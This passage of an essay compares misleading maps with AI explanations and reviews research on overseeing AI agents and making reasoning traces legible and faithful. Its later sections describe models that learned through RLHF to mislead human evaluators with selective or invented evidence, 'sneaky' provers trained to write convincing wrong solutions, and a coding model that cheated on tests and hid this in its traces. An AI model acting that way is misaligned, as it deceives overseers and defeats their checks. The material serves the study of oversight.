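Redrawing the boundaries has a similar effect. Suppose the government merges each northern district with the one below it. A and F together have a rate of 7.25%, B and E have 5.35%, and C and D have 5.3%. With the line at 7.5%, nothing is dark, and the map no longer shows F's problem. With the line at 5%, everything is dark. If F merges with E instead, their joint rate is 7.65%, and the 7.5% map colours both districts dark although E's own rate is ordinary. Employment is the same in every case, but the pattern on the map depends on the choice of boundaries. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem.

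In *Map Interpretation*, Prestby (2025) reproduces two maps of gun violence that the cartographer Daniel Huffman made from the same data. One uses pastel greens and puts most of the data into pale classes, so the problem looks minor. The other uses many classes in dark reds and adds a crosshair. Colour and decoration also contribute to the difference, so the pair doesn't show how much the classes matter by themselves.

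Grouping can also hide change over time. Prestby describes an interactive map of California wildfires from 1878 to 2018, which let readers see how the fires had changed over the years. An article on the news site RedState used a screenshot of the map with all 140 years in one layer, and cited the many old fires as evidence that wildfires were not getting worse. The screenshot could not support that conclusion because it did not show when the fires had happened.

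Someone reporting on an agent's work faces the same choices. If the agent fails on 10% of tasks that involve deleting files and 2% of all other tasks, a single average may look reassuring when deletions are rare. An overseer deciding whether to let the agent delete files needs the 10% figure. But splitting the results into very small groups could make a few chance failures look like a pattern.

### White lies, blunders and propaganda

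Monmonier distinguishes misleading maps largely by how the distortion arose. A readable map requires white lies, whereas blunders come from the mapmaker's ignorance or oversight. He warns that mapping software lets untrained people make professional-looking maps with unsuitable projections or misleading symbols. Propagandists distort maps deliberately to persuade.

Levine's *Review of How to Lie with Maps, Third Edition* describes Monmonier's examples of propaganda, which include maps from the Nazi period. Others used the Mercator projection, which enlarges places far from the equator, to make the Soviet Union and Communist China look more threatening. Monmonier gives advertisers and property developers their own chapters, since commercial motives can also affect what a map emphasises or leaves out.

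By this standard, the Tube map is a white lie. The chart of the shoals is probably a blunder, since Oxenbould and colleagues could not explain the omission and did not suggest it was intentional. But Monmonier's distinctions depend on what the mapmaker knew and wanted, which readers usually cannot know. The same map may also belong in different categories depending on its use. A Mercator map is suitable for plotting a course, a blunder in a lesson comparing the sizes of countries, and propaganda on a poster meant to make an enemy look huge.

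Readers are not very suspicious of maps that look ordinary. Prestby cites a 2012 experiment by Muehlenhaus in which people trusted blatant propaganda maps less than maps in a scientific style. In a 2024 thesis by Ly Toong Yi, only about a quarter of participants thought about trustworthiness or deception without prompting. Readers therefore get some warning from crude propaganda that they don't get from a plain map with a serious omission. The same is probably true of an agent's report. A reviewer might check the log after reading a boastful report, but has no reason to after reading a sober one that doesn't mention that the agent dropped records.

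### Harley on silences and power

In "Deconstructing the Map" (1989), the map historian J. B. Harley argued that even maps not made as propaganda aren't simply objective, because mapmakers follow social rules as well as rules of measurement, often without noticing. On older European maps, for example, a lord's castle might have a larger symbol than a village because of the lord's rank. The same rules can affect what mapmakers leave out. A colonial map could plot every river correctly but omit the inhabitants' villages, making the land look free to take.

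Harley argues that such silences reflect power even when nobody intends to deceive. The people who commission maps decide what is worth recording, and their choices become standard practice. Later mapmakers may then repeat an omission out of convention. Prestby similarly writes that all cartographers put some of their biases into a map, intentionally or not, but adds that the reader makes the final interpretation.

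We can accept all this and still judge maps by how accurate they are for a purpose. Sailors could check whether the reef was where the chart showed it, whatever India's reasons for surveying the shoals. Oxenbould and colleagues could call C-Map's chart deficient because a chart's main purpose is to warn mariners of danger. If accuracy were only an expression of power, we would have no basis for preferring the chart that showed the reef.

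This reply defends accuracy but doesn't settle who should choose the purpose. The colonial map may be accurate for finding rivers, but the people missing from it had no say in choosing that purpose. A similar question arises when a company such as OpenAI shows its customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons. The summary might be accurate enough for most customers, but the company's interests help determine what they can't check.

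### The dispute over the Mercator projection

A projection transfers the curved surface of the Earth to a flat map. Gerardus Mercator introduced his in 1569. It is very useful to navigators because a straight line on the map is a course with a constant compass bearing. To make this possible, the projection has to preserve angles, and as a result it distorts sizes.

On a globe, the lines of longitude get closer together towards the poles. On a Mercator map, they stay the same distance apart, so everything at latitude φ stretches from east to west by a factor of 1/cos φ. To keep the angles right, the map has to stretch by the same factor from north to south. Areas therefore grow by

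1 / cos² φ

compared with those at the equator. At 60 degrees, cos φ is 0.5, so a country appears four times too large. At 75 degrees, it appears about 15 times too large. This is why Greenland looks about as big as Africa, which is really about 14 times bigger. An equal-area projection compensates for the stretching in one direction by squeezing in the other, which distorts shapes. No flat map of the world can keep both angles and areas correct.

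In the 1970s and 1980s, the German historian Arno Peters argued that Mercator's projection was the basis of all modern world maps and had encouraged European imperialism. He promoted his own equal-area projection as the only truthful one. The map historian Matthew Edney disputes Peters's account of Mercator's projection in *Where are the Ghostbusters When You Need Them?* (2026), published on the website Mapping as Process. He writes that neither navigators nor makers of world maps used it widely before 1800. It became dominant for world maps only after 1918, and even then it had many competitors.

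The latest campaign against the projection, Correct the Map, began in April 2025, and the African Union endorsed it that August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The two advocacy groups that launched it, Africa No Filter and Speak Up Africa, favour Equal Earth, an equal-area projection that Bojan Šavrič, Bernhard Jenny and Tom Patterson created in 2018. In February 2026, the African Union adopted Equal Earth and urged its members to revise their school curricula.

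On 4 September 2026, the United Nations General Assembly voted by 164 to 1, with six abstentions, to encourage the use of Equal Earth and other equal-area projections. The resolution is non-binding and does not ban the Mercator projection. The passages that Edney quotes recognize that different projections suit different purposes and leave established navigational uses unchanged.

Some of the disagreement came from confusing a projection with a particular map. According to a transcript of the United Nations General Assembly debate, Ukraine abstained because Equal Earth maps showed Russian-occupied territory in a way it considered unacceptable. But Political Geography Now's *Africa and the World Map* (2026) explains that mapmakers can draw any borders they like using the same projection. One of the projection's inventors also makes a series of maps called Equal Earth, which helps explain the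 confusion. The European Union's *EU Explanation of Vote* (2026) stressed that the resolution concerned the relative sizes of landmasses and neither changed borders nor endorsed the maps on the Equal Earth website.

Supporters of equal-area maps did not all want the same projection. India's Permanent Mission to the UN argued that the resolution should not be read as endorsing any specific projection. France supported the resolution but chose another equal-area projection, Eckert IV.

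The United States, which cast the only vote against, said that the resolution belonged to a radical ideological project. Whatever the supporters' motives, they are right that Mercator's projection is a poor choice for comparing the sizes of continents. Their claims about its consequences need more evidence. Xinhua's *UN adopts resolution in favor of Equal Earth cartographic projection* (2026) reports that the resolution affirms that distortions of continental size have cognitive, geopolitical and socioeconomic effects, among others. Research on transport maps makes the cognitive effects plausible. In a 2008 study by Vertesi, Londoners asked to sketch their city relied heavily on the Tube map. But the claim that the projection harmed Africa's economy goes much further than the claim that people misjudge Africa's size, and the projection's geometry cannot show that such harm occurred.

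### What a blank space means

The crew of Vestas Wind could not tell whether plain blue on the chart meant that there was no reef or that the reef did not appear at that zoom level. The outlines were supposed to signal the second possibility, but only to someone who noticed them and knew what they meant. A single colour on the unemployment map is similarly ambiguous, because the districts that share it could have nearly equal rates or very different rates on the same side of a cutoff.

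The Tube map and the Mercator projection mislead readers who use them for tasks they were not made for. Readers can compare the lengths of lines on the Tube map, or the areas of countries on a Mercator map, by eye, but neither comparison is reliable. The designers could not avoid making these comparisons possible, since they had to draw the lines and countries at some size.

Explanations of AI systems can fail in both ways. If an agent's account mentions no deleted records, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent deleted none or the account doesn't cover deletions. If a feature is missing from an attribution graph, it may have been inactive, too minor to survive pruning, or part of the computation that the method could not interpret. An account written to help someone approve an analysis may later reach an investigator who wants to know why the analysis went wrong. The investigator may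 need the very steps that were cut first because they mattered least for the approval.

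## Do simpler explanations help people judge an AI system?

To test whether simpler explanations help, researchers give people different explanations of the same AI system and compare how they respond. Four outcomes are easy to confuse. If an agent dropped incomplete records from a data set, a reviewer who reads its one-page account might like the account, trust the agent more, get better at predicting what it would do with another data set, or notice that it dropped the records. An overseer most needs to notice the dropped records, and more trust helps only if the agent deserves it.

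In the experiments so far, people have mostly liked simpler, tidier explanations and have often trusted a system more after reading them. They also predicted a simple model's outputs better when they could see how it worked. But simpler explanations have rarely helped people catch errors, and in one experiment a tidier display made them more confident about the errors they had missed.

### Covering less or being less accurate

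An explanation can be simpler because it covers less of the system or because it describes the system less accurately. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied coverage ("completeness") and accuracy ("soundness") separately. An agent's account of its work is less complete if it omits steps, and less sound if it replaces forty real queries with a "typical" one.

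Researchers built a music recommender in which 100 decision trees, each a short series of tests on features such as loudness, voted on every song. The most accurate explanation showed a sample of those trees. A less accurate one showed a single tree that imitated the vote, and the least accurate gave a rule about a single feature. The most complete explanations also included a flow chart of the whole process, the system's confidence and all 15 listeners whose tastes it had drawn on. The least complete left out the flow chart and the confidence and showed only five listeners. Seventeen people with no background in computer science each received paper explanations with one of four combinations of accuracy and completeness. They listened to up to eight songs and explained why they thought the system had chosen each one.

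Kulesza and colleagues scored understanding by subtracting each person's incorrect statements about the recommender from the correct ones. They expected explanations of medium accuracy and completeness to work best, because more complete ones might overload people. But most people given the medium explanations scored near the bottom, while those given the most accurate and complete explanations got three of the four best scores. Accurate but incomplete explanations led to some of the worst scores. Complete but inaccurate ones led to the second-best average score, but also to the three lowest ratings of trust. One participant could not see why the explanation kept returning to loudness.

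With only four or five people per group, this is weak evidence that fuller explanations are better. The scoring may also have favoured them because they gave people more correct facts to repeat. Two other results are more worrying for overseers. People could barely tell inaccurate explanations from incomplete ones, since their ratings of the two qualities differed by an average of 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. Every participant also assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a complete list of its inputs.

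### Predicting a model and spotting its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that understanding a system often doesn't make its mistakes easier to spot. In four experiments with 3,800 online participants, people estimated the prices of flats with help from a model that multiplied each feature of a flat by a weight and added up the results. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Only some participants could see the weights. The versions gave the same predictions for almost every flat, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

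People found the two-feature model with visible weights easiest to predict, but they followed it no more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden weights. They would have made better estimates by copying either one. In the first experiment, they said they were slightly more confident in the simple, visible model, though they relied on it no more, so what people say about their trust may be a poor guide to how much they rely on a system. People did worst with the eight-feature model with visible weights. They were worse at predicting it, strayed further from it and made less accurate estimates.

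The researchers then showed participants a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this flat far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. This also happened in the second and fourth experiments. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it also disappeared for people who received a message saying the flat was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that studying the weights distracted people from the flat itself.

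A reviewer could follow the order of the third experiment by looking at the original data first and writing down how many records the results should cover. A lower number in the results would then stand out, which would make it harder to agree too readily with the agent's account.

### Trusting a system for the wrong reasons

People can predict what a system will do without knowing how it works. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked law students which facts a model should and should not use to judge whether defendants were too risky to release on bail. The students most wanted it to exclude race and gender, and to consider previous time in jail and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the other two. They showed 41 of the students either the model's own rules or one of three simplified explanations,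 and asked whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Match with the model's predictions | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

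Each group had only about ten students, but the differences were very large. They can't be due to how well the explanations matched the model, because all three matched it almost perfectly. Explanations that cite different features can all match the model because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race and gender. In the simplest case, two features always have the same value. If the model uses one and the explanation cites the other, the explanation will match every prediction and still give the wrong reason.

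Students who read the most trusted explanation could have used it to predict nearly all the model's decisions, yet they would have approved a model that they had said should not exist. Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore the model through several explanations, including ones that broke down its behaviour by race or gender. Only one of the six trusted it. Six people are too few to establish much, but these students could look for the features they objected to, while the others saw only what someone else had selected.

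More recent work suggests that even an empty explanation can persuade people. Research on how people explain things to each other has found that they prefer explanations that are selective, compare options, avoid statistics and sound conversational. Designers of AI explanations often follow these findings. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) built deceptive route-finding agents that exploited these preferences. Fifty people chose a route on a map marked with travel times, then saw an agent recommend a different, typically longer one.

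| How the agent presented its recommendation | How often people switched |
|---|---|
| Long, true and uninformative text about traffic and terrain | Over 43% |
| A comparison with slower routes only | Over 43% |
| Flattery about the user's good taste | 18% |
| General formulas for travel time | 15% |
| A plain table ranking the routes by speed, with no explanation | 10.7% |

88% of participants changed their route at least once. When Masters and colleagues asked which agent they would install in their car, 78% chose either the long-winded one or the one that made selective comparisons. The task was online, so a bad choice had no consequences, and people would probably be harder to persuade if they had to drive the longer route.

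Length made little difference here, since the longest explanation persuaded people about as often as the selective one. The table was also simple, but it showed how the routes compared on speed, the one fact people needed to reject the recommendation. The selective comparison omitted that fact by leaving out the faster routes. An agent's account could mislead a reviewer in the same way if it compared dropping the incomplete records only with worse options, such as filling the gaps with zeros.

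### What readers like

Reasoning traces are a hard test of readability because developers value them mainly for improving a model's answers. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four kinds of text for questions about which facts in a passage held at the same time. The first was the raw trace from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o-mini wrote the second, a summary of under 100 words, and the third, an explanation after the fact. A program produced the fourth by picking out the relevant facts and building a correct argument from them. Groups of 25 people each read five examples of one kind and rated them from 1 to 5.

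Readers liked the raw traces least. They rated how well they could follow each step at 3.46 for the raw traces, 4.54 for the summaries and 4.84 for the program's arguments, and they found the raw traces much more mentally demanding. But when Bhambri and colleagues used the same kinds of text to train four small models on this sort of question, the raw traces produced the most accurate answers in three of the four. The program's arguments, which readers had found easiest to follow, were among the least useful for training.

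Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve models and produce separate explanations for people. Readers would like this, but it would be risky for overseers, because a separately written explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. The study's ratings cannot settle whether it does, because for faithfulness, participants rated whether the text fitted the passage and whether it had major gaps. On gaps, they gave the raw traces 3.33 and the summaries 4.54, although a summary leaves out steps by design. Smooth text seems to make readers think that nothing is missing.

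Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, found a similarly strong preference for readable text. They showed 166 online shoppers six product reviews, each with an AI verdict on whether it was fake and two explanations. One explanation highlighted words in the review that had influenced a classifier, and the other was a short list of reasons in everyday language. For example, one reason was that the reviewer had bought the product as a Christmas present for a daughter and also as a birthday present for a son.

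Participants compared highlighting with written reasons on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written reasons much better). They preferred the written reasons on every measure, with averages of 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust. The lowest average was 0.83, for requiring less mental effort. Participants had good grounds for this preference, because a shopper can check whether a review contradicts itself but can do little with a highlighted "great".

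The written reasons were plausible to readers but may still reveal little about how the AI reached its verdict. Naveed and colleagues had interviewed ten people about what made them suspect a review, then instructed ChatGPT to give reasons of that kind rather than to reproduce its own decision logic. Yet participants strongly favoured the written reasons on understandability, a score based partly on whether the explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent.

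The study also shows why ratings are a weak substitute for tests. Satisfaction and understandability scores had a correlation of about 0.99, and trust and understandability scores about 0.97, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly. Participants were in effect repeatedly rating how much they liked the explanation. Only the mental effort scores did not follow this pattern. All six verdicts were correct, so the study could not test whether participants would trust a wrong one.

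### Reviewing an agent's work

Researchers have recently started to count how many errors people find in finished agent runs. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at a large technology company, each with 12 employees. In the first, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

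For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand: a flow chart of the agent's main steps, a short text linking its claims to screenshots, and a checklist of the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. The full record was available with all three. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flow chart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Those who missed an error often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap, and participants spent about a third longer on the checklist than on the others.

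On average, participants ranked the full interface last for preference but first for how much they thought it would help them check an answer. A developer who asks overseers which explanation they prefer could therefore choose the wrong one, even if the overseers know which would help them more.

The third study combined the checklist with links into the full record and tested it against the original interface. Twelve new participants judged 48 answers with each design. They judged 37 correctly with the new design and 35 with the old one, which is no meaningful difference. They found errors faster with the new design, taking about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they wrongly accepted a bad answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the old design. The green ticks may have contributed, because the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own record.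 An item got a tick if the agent had reported doing it, even if it had not.

An agent's record may often be wrong in that way. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that the most common error in its first study of agent users was a mismatch between the action an agent described and the one it carried out. Even a clear and complete summary of the descriptions could not reveal such an error. The participants usually looked at the final screenshot first and then worked through the steps from the beginning. Some still overlooked the step with the error because the agent had carried on and they expected it to correct itself.

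*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) found a similar gap between how helpful people considered a tool and how much it improved their results. Sixteen people used Pista, which explained an agent's steps and let users explore alternatives. They rated it significantly more helpful than an ordinary agent and found slightly more problems per session (2.12 compared with 1.75), but their success rates were 0.53 with Pista and 0.50 without. The explanations may not have caused even this small gain, since only ten of the 16 participants opened them, while 15 explored alternatives.

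Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *From Review to Reuse*. They turned completed agent runs into interactive graphs, with boxes for operations and arrows showing how data passed between them. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed runs that contained errors, some caused by the prompt and others by the agent. They understood the runs better and found more errors with the graph than when they had only the prompt-based version of the task.

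This does not necessarily conflict with the poor results for the flow chart, because the two studies made different comparisons. The flow chart was compared with other kinds of summary, and everyone who used it could also open the full record. Wu and colleagues compared having a graph with not having one, and some of the errors in their study were difficult or impossible to detect from the final output. A picture of the process helps a lot when someone would otherwise see only the result. The reviewer could not discover the dropped records from a finished chart, but might find them in a graph with a box labelled "remove incomplete rows".

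How people used the flow chart also mattered. Wu and colleagues found that participants mainly succeeded when they checked several sources against each other. People who relied on the flow chart because its steps seemed sensible were not doing this. The flow chart could therefore help reviewers find the right part of the log, but mislead those who read it instead of the log.

### From lay readers to trained overseers

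Many of these participants were members of the public doing a short task for a small payment. The people who priced flats got between $1 and $2.50 however well they did. A trained overseer would know more and have more reason to care, so we might expect better results from one.

Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from trusting an explanation too much. The law students knew something about bail decisions, and 16 of the 47 in the original group reported in-depth knowledge. The technology workers who missed the agent's errors had experience with agents. *Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) discusses an experiment in which people with and without a background in AI watched robots cross a field of boulders and lava. One robot's only explanation was to recite unlabelled numbers. These were its estimates of how good each possible action was, and they didn't show why one action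 was better than another.

Both groups trusted the numbers too much. People without AI training thought that something so hard to understand must be intelligent. People with AI training associated numbers with logical thinking, and some expected to be able to use them later. They rated this robot as the hardest to understand but also as more intelligent. Their misplaced trust may be more dangerous, because they believed they could act on the numbers.

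Experts can still get more out of a detailed explanation if they use it differently. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed flats that their model would price badly. They saw from its weights that it put a high value on every extra bathroom, so they designed a flat with three bathrooms and one bedroom. Seeing the same weights made ordinary participants less likely to correct the model's price for that flat. The researchers had time to study the model and were looking for a weakness, while the participants had one flat after another to price. A reviewer with ten minutes is closer to the participants, whatever the reviewer's training, while an investigator is more like the researchers.

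Errors may also be harder to catch at work than in an experiment. In the controlled test of the checklist, half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants knew that judging them was the whole task. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life. A professional reviewer might see one bad run in fifty and have other work waiting, so these experiments could overestimate how many errors overseers catch. A company could measure this by adding runs with known errors to its reviewers' usual queue and counting how many the reviewers catch with each kind of explanation.

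## Can training make explanations readable without making them less faithful?

Developers can also train a model to write better explanations. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well. What the model learns therefore depends on what the score measures.

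Suppose a developer asks reviewers to rate the data-analysis agent's reports and rewards the agent for high ratings. If the agent discloses that it dropped every record with a missing value, reviewers may ask awkward questions, so it could get a higher rating by leaving this out. Suppose instead the developer gives each report to a second analyst, who has the original data but not the agent's results, and rewards the agent when the analyst gets the same results. Failing to mention the dropped records would then lower the agent's reward, because the analyst would keep them and get different figures. Rewarding reproducible results therefore encourages something closer to faithfulness than ratings do, since ratings reward plausibility. But an unfaithful report could still score well if it led the analyst to the same figures by a method the agent didn't use.

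### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People judge a sample of responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot learns to write responses that the second model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects people's ability to spot mistakes. One small model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and another wrote programs. Readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and students had ten minutes to judge each program.

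| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong judgements, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitating judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, imitating general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate in any of these cases. In the first case, readers ended up doing worse than chance. After training, the question-answering models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model made fewer of the errors that people usually look for, but its programs were harder to read.

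Wen and colleagues trained a model with a reward that stood in for human approval. A pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest. The model learned to satisfy a hurried reviewer even though no reviewer took part in its training. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on this model. These models were far weaker than current ones, so the size of the effect may have changed, but any reward based on quick approval creates the same incentive.

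### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues tried to reward solutions that a weaker reader could check. In their 2024 experiments at OpenAI, a large model called the prover solved school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model called the verifier judged whether each solution was correct. The prover had two roles, which the researchers assigned in the prompt. In its helpful role it had to write correct, convincing solutions, and in its sneaky role it had to write incorrect solutions that were just as convincing. Each round of training went as follows:

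1. The verifier studied a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions and learned to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover practised both roles against this verifier.
3. The researchers added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training material, then restarted both models from their original state for the next round.

A solution that the verifier scored below average received a reward of −1. Any other solution received a reward equal to its margin above the average, with the sign reversed if the solution did not suit the prover's role. For example, a helpful prover would get 0.6 for a correct solution that scored 0.6 above average, and −0.6 for an incorrect solution with the same score.

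With each round of the game, the verifier became harder to fool and the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. The researchers also gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained a prover only to be correct, it began to solve each problem in several ways and later wrote largely unintelligible text that still ended in the right answer. The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. When the researchers used the game instead, the contractors' accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose from round to round. By the end, far more of these solutions were correct than the original model's, but they were only about as legible.

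The game also reduced accuracy, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the game-trained prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct.

The results depend on how the prover is rewarded and on the size of the verifier. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, its accuracy could fall below 20% within a round, because it had found wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. Repeated rounds often made the verifier harder to fool, but a small pilot study found no clear benefit for human readers. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and legibility was poor when it had as much as the prover. The reader used in training has to be weaker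 than the writer but still able to follow a good explanation.

### Does legibility have to cost accuracy?

Kim and Lee divided the work between two models. A solver learned only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrote its solution so that a verifier could check it, but had to keep the solver's answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated versions 56.9%. A single model trained on a version of the original game got 22.3%.

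The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Kim and Lee note that their single model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of its poor performance. They also did not test the translations on people, though the texts generally became shorter and better structured. They measured faithfulness only by whether the translator gave the same answer as the solver. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and a translator that keeps a wrong answer has to argue for it. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that such a translator is trying to trick the verifier, as a sneaky translator does.

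*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* made a broader comparison, using about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 models. It gave two much weaker models the opening part of a trace and recorded how often they then reached the right answer. By this measure, more accurate models tended to write slightly less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so high accuracy doesn't rule out helpful traces.

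Kimi's traces were also among the longest and most repetitive. No model ranked in the top three on every measure, and those that wrote briefly tended to leave out steps a weaker reader needed. The models differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't show what caused the pattern. But it suggests that an overseer in a hurry may face a harder trade-off than a weak model that can read thousands of words in seconds.

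### Rewarding reasoning that others can finish

A method called REMUL, from *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, rewards a model when other models can continue its reasoning to the same answer. It works as follows:

1. A "speaker" model, such as Qwen3-14B, writes a reasoning trace and an answer.
2. Software makes three shortened copies, with the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the trace's lines.
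3. Three "listener" models continue each copy without seeing the speaker's answer. One is Qwen3-14B, and the other two are models of similar size from other developers.
4. The speaker earns one point for each listener's answer that matches its own, up to nine.

The reward depends only on whether the answers match, not on whether they are correct. Used alone, it lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points. The researchers tried adding three points for a correct answer, but the two goals interfered with each other. The matching reward rose slowly, while the correctness reward stopped improving.

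REMUL therefore protects accuracy in a separate step. After training the speaker with the matching reward, the researchers add a small set of new weights and train them on questions with known answers. They count only errors in the final answer, so this step doesn't directly teach the model to reason in a different style. They then merge the new weights into the model.

The table gives averages for Qwen3-14B over four sets of reasoning problems. The middle column shows how often the model acknowledged a planted hint that had changed its answer. Legibility is an automated grade out of 100.

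| Training | Accuracy | Hint acknowledged | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.3% | 65.9% | 93.2 |
| Matching reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 94.7 |
| Correctness reward only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 91.1 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 93.2 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 94.1 |

Training only for faithfulness raised legibility by 1.5 points, and training only for correctness lowered it by 2.1. Legibility and faithfulness improved together here, but both conflicted with correctness. REMUL mostly avoided this conflict by training for faithfulness and correctness in separate steps.

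The method worked well only when the listeners were different from the speaker. With three copies of Qwen3-14B as listeners, accuracy held up but most of the gain in acknowledging hints disappeared. A copy of the speaker may fill a gap in the reasoning as the speaker would have, so the speaker isn't penalized for leaving it. A team could miss gaps in the same way if it tests its explanations only on colleagues who already know the system.

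The researchers also tried rewarding the model directly for citing hints. It then cited them 78.4% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 46.4%. It also did worse than the original model on two other tests of faithfulness, one that forced it to answer partway through its trace and one that inserted mistakes into the trace. These results suggested that it now relied less on what it wrote. Training on a hint test can therefore improve a model's score on that test while making the model less faithful.

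These results don't show that training can make explanations more readable without making them less faithful. The original traces already scored 93 out of 100, which left little room for improvement, and the grading did not penalise length. REMUL's traces were about 5% shorter on three of the four problem sets and slightly longer on the fourth, so they would still be too long for a reviewer with ten minutes. The matching reward could also give full points to a trace that stated its answer in the first line, or to a vague trace on a question that every listener would have answered the same way anyway.

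### Rewarding traces that say something specific

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used a reward that closes part of this loophole. Their method has a model write several traces and outputs for the same prompt. It then compares how likely an output is after its own trace with how likely it is on average across all the traces:

reward = log(probability after its own trace / average probability after all the traces)

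They also divide the reward by the length of the output. Suppose there are four traces, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after every trace, the reward is log(1), or zero, because its own trace made it no more likely than the others did.

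A model could still cheat by developing a private code that makes its outputs predictable only to itself. The method penalises the model for changing how it responds to a given trace, which discourages a new code but doesn't rule one out.

Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which lowered their combined score for coverage and legibility on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method then recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. This experiment is closer to the overseer's problem than the REMUL results because it measures what happens when length matters.

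They also tested a coding model that often cheated on its tasks and wrote traces that hid this. Before the new training, a monitor that read the traces caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterwards it caught 37.4%, with only slightly more false alarms, and the model cheated much less often. The traces also became more than four times as long, but rewarding length alone raised the detection rate only to 3.9%. The traces gave a better account of what the model did, too. Before the training, they often described a general solution when the program just contained the expected test results, and they did this less often afterwards.

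The evidence is weaker for models that had nothing wrong with them. On questions of ethical judgement, the share of traces containing at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 15% to 18%, which could be chance. The traces nearly doubled in length, and the share of passages that mattered fell from 7.3% to 4.3%, so a reader would have to search through more text to find each one.

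An informative trace may also leave out what the overseer wants to know. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which used an earlier version of this reward, acknowledges that a trace can become more informative about an output without revealing more about a particular property of it. For instance, the agent's trace could become a better guide to the final report's layout and still not mention the dropped records.

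### Traces that drift into unreadable text

Some models have developed hard-to-read reasoning traces without anyone wanting them to. When a developer rewards only the final answer, the reasoning doesn't have to stay in ordinary language. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that such rewards are not enough to produce traces that others can check or that affect the answer.

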